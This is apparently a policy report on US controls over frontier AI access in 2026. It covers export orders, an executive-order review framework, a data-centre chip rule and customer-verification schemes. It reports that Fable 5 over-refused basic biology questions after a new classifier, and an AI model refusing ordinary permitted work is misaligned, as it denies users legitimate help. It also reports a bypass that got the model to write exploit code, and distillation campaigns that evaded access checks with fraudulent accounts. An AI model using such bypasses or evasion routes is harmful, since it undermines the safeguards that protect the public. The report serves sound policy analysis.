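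Even as written, the order came close to a worldwide ban, since about 96 percent of the world's people are not American. It treated British and Japanese users the same as Iranian ones. Anthropic did not say whether it covered US permanent residents, who are exempt from the usual deemed-export rules.

The government gave little public detail about its reasons. The letter cited national security, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found the weakness themselves. But according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

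Two days after the order, a senior administration official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it dealt with the weakness, and said this had damaged the government's trust in the company (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If the official's account is right, the order depended partly on the supplier's behavior, which is much harder for other developers to plan around than a technical limit.

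Anthropic's first objection was to the substance of the order. It ran the same tests on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also called the bypass narrow. Before the release, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model resist every attempt, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to everyone.

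Anthropic also objected to the process. By 12 June it had received only verbal evidence. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and needed this result, though anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat them. They answer the charge about this particular bypass well, but they do less to address the broader concern about Fable's safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable differs from it only in its safeguards. The company also thinks somebody will probably find a universal bypass eventually. An official who heard of one bypass three days after the release could reasonably have worried that another would expose more of the model's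 capabilities.

The choice of whom to exclude is harder to defend, because the bypass worked equally well for an American criminal. The most likely explanation is that export controls give the Commerce Department power over what reaches foreigners, but little power to stop an American at home from using an American product. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

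The order also fits poorly with how BIS used to read its own rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had long held that no export occurred when a company ran ordinary commercial software on an American server and foreigners used it remotely, provided that they could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology. People use Fable in much the same way.

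On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so for four days the measure worked as a list of approved users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Germany's international broadcaster, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them proactively, and to cooperate with the government, in return for the lifting of the controls.

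Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints within days that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks more than before. The dispute therefore ended with a tighter limit on what the model would do for anyone, which replaced a nationality test that Anthropic could not apply.

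One lasting result may be a common scale for rating bypasses, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find out about it.

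Anthropic's evidence suggests that the June bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. If the two sides had agreed on a scale, they could at least have argued about a score on 12 June. But the companies are writing the scale that would be used to judge their own products, and officials may want their own version.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

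Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a gentler response to the same danger. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and use it to identify "covered frontier models". According to Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lead the work on the benchmark and the threshold. The director of the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as covered.

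Under the order, a developer that takes part gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may wait considerably longer. Officials also help the developer choose the partners, whereas Anthropic drew up a similar group of about 40 organisations itself for Mythos Preview in April.

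A hospital outside the group would have to wait, though its suppliers might use the time to fix the software it runs. A hospital inside the group might not gain much directly either. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published Rosen and O'Brien's report, notes that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and that a powerful model alone will not make them safer.

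*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and left agencies to settle the definition by 1 August. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), White House staff went through the framework with large technology companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy told the reporters that it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exempt open-weight models.

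The exemption has some logic, because open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. But nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is most useful for the open models that the framework reportedly leaves out.

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public, and it remained secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the national security law site Lawfare. Conner asked which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could affect safety testing, since the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that tested Fable's safeguards before its release. If American developers had to exclude the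 institute, they would lose an experienced tester, and the British government would lose its early view of models that its citizens use.

The researchers at IAPS broadly welcomed the order on the day Trump signed it but had further worries. Theo Bearman noted that the government does all the benchmarking itself, with no apparent role for independent evaluators, and that the test covers hacking but not biological or nuclear dangers. He also doubted that evaluators would get enough time, having seen outside testers struggle to reach firm conclusions in short testing periods. Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies keep for internal use, because developers often use their strongest models internally long before releasing them to the public.

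Officials have good reason to keep the test tasks secret, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. But neither concern obviously applies to a document about which companies should submit their models, when, and what happens next.

The framework is formally voluntary, and the White House has consistently presented it that way. The Congressional Research Service agrees that the order stops short of licensing, but sees this as a weakness because the review would miss important models if a major developer declined to take part. Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system.

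Events that summer give Conner's label some support. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely in July, after a preview for the government that DeepLearning.AI's article calls "government-mandated", although the White House had not yet finished its voluntary framework. Developers had also just seen the Commerce Department take Anthropic's two best models off the market within hours. A company that declined to take part would know that it could receive a similar letter from the department.

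Taking part in the review does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a shutdown. Anthropic received the letter even though it had worked with officials on the approach behind the executive order and had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release. The shutdown gives developers a strong reason to submit their models, but no published account describes a company facing consequences for refusing, so it is unclear how voluntary the review is in practice.

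### The November rule on data centres

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 sets a public threshold of 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of processing performance. Sellers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than that amount to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China.

The rule changes BIS's position that providing computing power through the cloud falls outside the export rules. According to Wiley, BIS took that position in a January 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014. This let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy without a licence. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, presents the rule as bringing remote access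 into line with the controls on shipping chips. Unusually, the release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

**How many chips is 12 million TPP?** Newer chips reach the limit sooner, so the number shrinks as chips improve.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that together reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | About 15,800 | About 760 |
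| Nvidia B200 (a generation after the H200) | About 36,000 | About 335 |

The H200 figure comes from applying BIS's formula to Nvidia's published speed. It is consistent with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which puts the H200 and AMD's MI325X below 21,000 TPP each. At 21,000 TPP per chip, about 570 chips would reach the limit. The think tank IFP calculates that 75,000 B200s have 1.7 times the processing performance of 100,000 H200s, so one B200 equals nearly 2.3 H200s. Nvidia also sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, and at most four such racks fit under the limit.

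This is a small amount of computing by the standards of the leading developers. On 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a customer achieved 40 percent of that, reaching 10^26 training operations would take more than ten years:

10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

But training keeps getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months. At a threefold annual gain, it would need about fourteen months. A limit that looks strict in 2026 may not prevent much by the end of 2028 unless BIS lowers it.

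The rule counts computing power by location. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work and data and operate as one, so an operator with three connected sites cannot avoid the rule by putting 5 million TPP in each. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H200s from each of several operators with unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model, because chips that train together have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for answering users' requests, which are easy to divide between sites. It is less clear whether the rule counts customers together or separately, for example when a data centre has twenty small Chinese tenants, because BIS's introduction refers to both "companies" and "an entity". Morrison Foerster advises businesses to comment on how BIS adds up the total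 before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

Several details make the rule hard to avoid. A later change of customers can trigger it even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. The rule also drops the usual exception for foreign products that contain only a small share of American technology, so restricted chips remain covered inside a foreign-made server. Under export law, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so a company can't protect itself by failing to ask.

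### What a headquarters test needs to know

A headquarters test needs no list of names. A data centre operator checks where the customer and its ultimate owner have their headquarters, and the rule applies if either headquarters is in China, even if no official has heard of the customer. BIS doesn't have to collect evidence, hold a vote or publish an entry for each company.

The difficulty then lies in finding out who owns the customer. Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 1,000 H200s, and a Shenzhen company owns it through a Cayman Islands holding company. The documents the data centre normally sees all give a Singapore address. The rule covers the customer because of its Shenzhen owner, but the data centre can find that out only by tracing the ownership through two registers, one of which may be closed to it. Unlike the suspended ownership rule, this test doesn't require any company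 in the chain to be on a list, but it needs the same kind of information.

BIS requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. This is broader than the headquarters test. A Chinese citizen who personally owns a Singapore company is not a parent company with headquarters in China, so the wording of that test might not cover the business unless it was renting on behalf of a Chinese firm. The checks should still reveal the owner, and the data centre would then have to decide how to treat the customer.

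Licence requirements for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries date from 2023, but they caused confusion, and BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to clarify them. According to Quartz (2026), Reuters had raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places such as Malaysia had bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries without the necessary licences. The uncertainty followed BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance did not change the legal test, but sellers evidently had not all applied it in the same way.

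Officials review licence applications case by case, so an application can succeed. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell H200s to China itself the same way. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under that policy, more than a thousand times as many as the data centre limit allows without a licence. The November rule therefore lets officials decide on large rentals, as they already did on large purchases, rather than cutting Chinese companies off from this class of chip.

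### The first weeks of the data centre rule

Nvidia reacted before the rule took effect by telling customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, Morales reported on 17 November in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026). On the same day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

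Data centres that were already serving covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, and to add people who take part in it to the Entity List, although the rule itself doesn't depend on an actor list.

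The only figure for the rule's effect so far comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work, reports that the firm had tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by 5 December, a little over two weeks after the rule took effect. Some of the delayed business may resume once licences arrive, and the total doesn't show how much of the computing would have gone to training advanced models. Data centres appear to have stopped or postponed deals before BIS had penalised anyone. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. This is consistent with the rule's limit, which many small, unconnected rentals might stay under.

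### Nationality compared with headquarters

The November rule has not forced any data centre to shut out all its customers, as the June order forced Anthropic to do. This is partly because the rule's capability threshold limits identity checks to large customers, whereas Anthropic would have had to check an enormous number of individuals. A customer renting 760 H200s at, say, two dollars an hour each spends about $13 million a year, and will have met a salesperson and negotiated a contract. A data centre has few customers of this size and can research each one.

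The order to Anthropic took effect the evening it arrived, whereas BIS gave existing data centre services 90 days' notice. With the same notice, Anthropic might have asked users for identity documents, as OpenAI already did for its strongest security tools, and kept access open for some Americans. It would still have had to rely on business customers to determine which of their staff could have access.

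Nationality, once checked, is more reliable than the location of a company's headquarters. A passport establishes it for most people, and few can change their citizenship quickly, but a company can open a new head office in Singapore within weeks and move its founders there. The rule still applies if the company's parent stays in China. If the owners move the parent too, a data centre that asks only about headquarters will get a truthful answer and rent them the chips, even if the same engineers are doing the same work.

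## Customer checks for frontier AI, step by step

A data centre that rents out hundreds of advanced chips can have staff research each large customer. An AI developer with millions of users needs a routine that handles most of them automatically and leaves a few for staff to review. Banks already have such a routine. US law requires them to identify each customer and its beneficial owners, look more closely at risky customers, keep monitoring their accounts and report suspicious activity (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

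Suppose a firm with five staff and an office in Lisbon wants access to a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. The firm says its business is testing other companies' defences, and a holding company in Cyprus owns 60 percent of it. The developer has to decide whether to believe the firm and, if so, how much to let it do with the model.

### Proving who is asking

For ordinary use the firm may have to show very little. In April 2025 OpenAI announced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its latest models through the API, the interface that lets a customer's own software call a model. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, this would probably mean showing a government photo ID from a permitted country and proving a connection to the organisation. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification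 for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) said that the check covers organisations, not individual users. OpenAI can therefore check the passport of the firm's director without learning who else uses the account.

OpenAI asks for more before it relaxes its safeguards for security work. Its trusted access programme, now called Daybreak, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The checks for individuals include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's current rules also require individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan and register a physical security key, a small device for signing in. An organisation fills in a form about itself and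 its work, and OpenAI then checks the sender's identity and some basic facts about the business.

The security key protects against stolen accounts, which a passport check can't do. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key alone wouldn't give a thief access.

The most important unknown is probably how many forged documents pass. OpenAI's pages on Daybreak give no figure for forgeries accepted or genuine applicants refused. AI has made it much easier to produce a convincing picture of a passport, and it threatens live checks too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could use AI-generated footage to fake a remote video inspection of a data centre. Online identity checks that rely on photographs or video of a face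 have the same weakness. Even a perfect forgery detector would miss somebody who pays a stranger to apply with a genuine passport.

Suppose, for illustration, that an identity check stops 95 percent of forgeries and that each attempt is independent. A criminal who tries 20 forged passports has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one account. Someone who wants 20,000 accounts would need about 400,000 forgeries. Such a check would do little against a patient individual, but it would make a very large network of false accounts much more expensive.

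OpenAI has disclosed a technical fault in its verification process. It removed Daybreak access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. It called this its own error and apologised, but didn't state in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had wrongly gained access.

### Owners and lists

The passport identifies the applicant, who may have no say in running the firm. For companies that rent very large amounts of computing power, Egan and Heim would also ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number, the directors' names, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and ID number. The provider would check these against government registers.

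The checks use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. If two brothers own the Cyprus company equally, each indirectly owns 30 percent of the Lisbon firm, so the checks should identify both. This is broader than BIS's suspended ownership rule, which applies only when listed parties hold at least half. The checks would also identify someone who runs the firm but owns only a small stake, if the firm discloses that person's role.

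Anthropic restricts customers by the nationality of their owners, without needing a list of named companies. Since September 2025 it has barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites national security as the reason for not selling to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. If the brothers held their shares for a company in Shenzhen, Anthropic would refuse the Lisbon firm even if it had an excellent record and was on no government's list.

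The developer still has to discover the Shenzhen company. About half of the company providers that replied in the shell-company experiments didn't ask for proper identification, so the records may be wrong from the start. Commercial databases can trace some hidden connections, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that incomplete or outdated data can let a sophisticated buyer through. They rate the effectiveness of enhanced customer checks as "medium", based on judgement rather than a measured error rate.

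The developer then screens every name it has collected. For chip sellers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend the Entity List, OFAC's lists and three others, which cover people barred from exporting, companies BIS couldn't verify and military users. The brothers' birth dates make matching more reliable, but screening will find nothing if they have never come to official attention.

### What the customer says it will do

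Next the developer asks what the firm wants the model for. OpenAI may ask Daybreak applicants about their security skills and the defensive work they plan. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, the customer promises that its answers are true and that it will report any changes, and a false answer is a serious breach of contract. The customer must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise from prohibited use of the customer's access, and the usual limit on liability does not apply.

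An honest firm has good reason to take these promises seriously and will probably monitor closely who uses its account. But a criminal hiding behind a company with no assets has little to lose by signing. In that case, the statement is mainly useful because the developer can compare it with the customer's later behaviour and has clear grounds for ending the contract.

A developer can compare a firm's stated purpose with public records of its business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this check for buyers of computing power, since a small biology laboratory using an enormous amount would look odd. They rate the check "low" because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company in the right business. A hacker's most convenient cover is a security firm, so the Lisbon firm would pass this check whether or not its story was true.

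Visiting the customer can also fail to uncover deception. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. The visit failed even though machines are far easier to check than intentions.

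### Approval for a level of capability

The developer doesn't have to choose between refusing the Lisbon firm and giving it everything. OpenAI had four levels of access for security work in November 2026:

| Level | Who can get it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
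| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with extra approval | Organisations approved for the model | GPT-6 Cyber |

A firm with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. It would need Red to have the model write working attack code for an authorised test. With Red, it could test a client's network if the client gave explicit permission, but it couldn't let the client use the tools. A request to probe a server looks much the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed, so OpenAI relies partly on the firm's word that it has permission.

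Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. With the newest models, the user must also select the access level for the request, or normal safeguards apply. A stranger who got into the firm's ordinary account would not automatically reach the stronger tools. Paying more doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

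Anthropic used only two access levels in June 2026, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted organisations. A firm outside the trusted group had no intermediate option like Daybreak Blue. Under Executive Order 14409, government officials may also help choose the first users of some models.

A developer that assigns access this way sells the product, writes the test for access and grades the results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the access levels and the evidence required for each. That could make decisions more consistent between companies, and a refused customer would know which standard it had failed. The process might be slow, because the body would have to make a new decision for each new model with new abilities.

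No error rate is available for this step. To calculate one, a developer would have to publish how many applicants it approved, how many it refused, and how many approved customers later misused the model. Even then, it would not know how many of the refused applicants would not have misused it.

### Monitoring and removal

An approved firm can change hands, hire a criminal or lose control of its credentials. OpenAI therefore makes customers responsible for everything done with their approved accounts and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can also demand more documents at any time, or suspend access without a refund.

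A provider of computing power can monitor a customer without reading its data. Egan and Heim point out that providers already count chip-hours for billing, and usually know how many chips a customer has ordered and how they are connected. With this information, a provider can notice when a project grows far beyond its stated size, or when a customer that promised only to run a model appears to be training one, but it can't determine what the model is for.

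Removing a customer's access is the simplest step to carry out but the hardest to make last. According to OpenAI, a Daybreak user who turns off the required account security can lose access, and then has to fix the setup, verify again and go through another review. That works for an honest user who has made a mistake, but someone banned for misuse can return under another identity, as the operator of the covert research platform did within days in May 2026.

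OpenAI has responded by banning whole networks of linked accounts, thousands in a week and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report on OpenAI's campaign against distillation. This makes coming back more expensive, but any link between accounts can have an innocent explanation. Forty students who sign up from the same building for the same course may look coordinated. The report doesn't give the number of bans OpenAI later reversed.

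### Thousands of customers who were the same customer

The clearest evidence of how sign-up checks fail comes from distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. (Some later accounts, including one in Just Security, say "more than" 24,000, but Anthropic's own figure is approximate.)

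| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given separately | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Not given separately | Over 13 million |
| All three | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so checking accounts one at a time would have missed much of this activity. It might have worked better against Moonshot, whose hundreds of accounts must have averaged several thousand exchanges each.

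Anthropic already refused customers in China and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so its rules excluded all three developers. The rules did not stop them because they bought access through resellers, and their names were not on the accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the developers mostly from technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after millions of exchanges.

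The accusation comes from a competitor that supports tighter export controls, and Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data. Other evidence supports it, though. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 8 September, three US security agencies warned of such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which they said dated back to at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

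Despite the publicity, another attempt began in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the operators tried to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts connected with the campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The operators did not get direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

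Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. Students and new companies have little history for a developer to examine, so programmes for them help impostors as well as honest newcomers.

There is much less evidence about access to restricted models. The claim that a China-linked group reached Mythos Preview is unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's verification fault let in anyone dangerous. Vetting probably works better for small groups, because a developer can examine 40 organisations far more carefully than millions of accounts. But a stolen account inside a trusted organisation would be harder to notice, because the developer expects hacking requests from it.

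### The same checks for rented computing

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power identify certain customers, check who owns them and report high-risk ones to the government. The checks would have applied only to customers above a limit on total training operations, which the government could set at about the amount used for GPT-4. An outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, so the scheme would have covered a handful of customers who could easily afford the paperwork.

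Heim and Egan (2023) supported a limit of 10^26 operations in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS that December. They wanted providers to stop companies on the Entity List from exceeding the limit, without banning every Chinese customer. They argued mainly that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any moment, whereas a seller can't recall a chip. A total ban might also push Chinese companies towards providers in countries with weaker rules, where the United States would see less.

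A published limit gives customers a reason to stay just below it. After US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project between several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method that would show a provider only whether a customer near the limit was also buying a lot elsewhere. Providers would need a method like this because competition law may restrict what they can tell each other. More efficient training is a bigger problem for the scheme. Egan and Heim warned in their original proposal that the limit might have to fall as training improved. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so they would have stayed under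 the limit without being split between providers.

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account, however little computing they used. BIS said the duty would extend to foreign resellers and that the department could restrict access for foreign hackers. The drawback is that Americans would have had to prove who they were too, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

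The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, but the order that called for customer identification dates from his own first term. As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access, and Congress had before it a bill to give BIS that power. BIS's data centre rule of November 2026 instead puts the conditions on the chips.

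The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already done this on a smaller scale in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The buyer has to run know-your-customer procedures that keep prohibited parties, such as military users and companies on the Entity List, from using the chips remotely. The seller gives BIS a description of those procedures and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips also may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence without BIS's approval. Read literally, this could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s.

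The check is weak because a Chinese data centre carries it out, and the data centre has little reason of its own to turn away a Chinese military institute. BIS says it will routinely confirm that what applicants certify is accurate. But it expected the rule to bring 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application, which may be enough time to complete a form but not to find out who uses a data centre.

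Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review whether exporters have done their know-your-customer (KYC) checks properly, because BIS has too few staff and old technology. Auditors would help only if exporters reported the right customers, so the proposal also has BIS compare the reports with its shipping records.

Enforcement probably matters more than the exact wording of the rules. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

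### Privacy

A developer that runs all these checks may hold a customer's passport details along with a record of everything the customer has asked. A thief could use this data for blackmail, and a government could demand it. A journalist who studies a spy agency's software has good reason to avoid such a record. Daybreak approval does not include an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data.

Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses information that cloud companies already collect for billing, so nobody has to look at a customer's code. That answers the worry about trade secrets, but owners would still have to hand over their home addresses and dates of birth. Another concern is that Egan and Heim's list of warning signs includes directors with current ties to research institutions in a "country of concern", which would flag many ordinary Chinese academics. The provider would report them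 to the government, and they might never find out.

A better approach is to ask fewer people for identification. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would allow anonymous use of low-capability systems for learning and tighten identity checks as capability rises. A developer can also keep passports separate from its own records by having a specialist company check them and report only whether they passed. The developer would then lose some ability to recognise banned users who return, so it might need the specialist to keep a record of them.

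### People who can't prove who they are

An identity check also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in some regions or to anyone under 18. A capable security researcher may fail because they are a refugee without a valid passport, or because the software can't read their genuine document. If an applicant remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. A company on the Entity List at least has a formal right to ask for removal.

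Excluded people can still use ordinary ChatGPT, unlike people on a sanctions list, and OpenAI has a reason to say little about its checks, since details would help forgers. Neither fact prevents a human review. A developer could accept other evidence from somebody whose documents fail the checks, such as a letter from a known employer or a public record of finding and reporting flaws. Reviews would cost money, but far fewer people apply for the strongest tools than use the ordinary ones.

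### The advantage to large firms

Large companies find these checks easier because they have compliance staff, a long record and systems that control which employees can use what. Individuals normally can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models, while a bank's security team might. The Lisbon firm can apply for Red as a business, but it would compete for limited places with companies OpenAI already knows.

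OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help a hospital that can't afford the tools, but it does much less for an independent researcher, whose problem is eligibility.

Checks can also burden small suppliers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect their scheme to cost far less, because its high limit would affect mainly the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The Commerce Department's proposal had no such limit for identity checks. Most of i2Coalition's members are small or medium-sized, according to its response to that proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). A web host of that size would have had to check its foreign customers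 even if none of them had ever trained an AI model.

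## What each basis catches and what it costs, in numbers

A developer that restricts access can mistakenly serve a malicious customer or refuse an honest one. The example below counts both kinds of mistake for a hypothetical developer that has one million customers, 100 of them malicious, and whose best model can find and exploit software flaws.

The developer has three options. Under a list-only policy, it screens everyone against an actor list and gives full access to those who pass. Under a full block, no customer gets the hacking abilities. Under vetted access, only customers who apply and pass know-your-customer checks get them. Every input is an assumption, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

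| Input | Assumed value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customers | 100 in a million | No published count |
| Malicious customers that are listed or that a listed party owns | 20 | Lone actors: a first offender is on no list |
| Those of the 20 that trade under the listed name | 10 | Shell companies: a new subsidiary is cheap |
| Chance that screening finds a listed name | 90% | Screening: 90% for exact names in UK tests, 75% for variants |
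| Honest customers whom the software flags | 1%, about 10,000 | Screening: TransUnion's rate went from about 5% to 0.5% |
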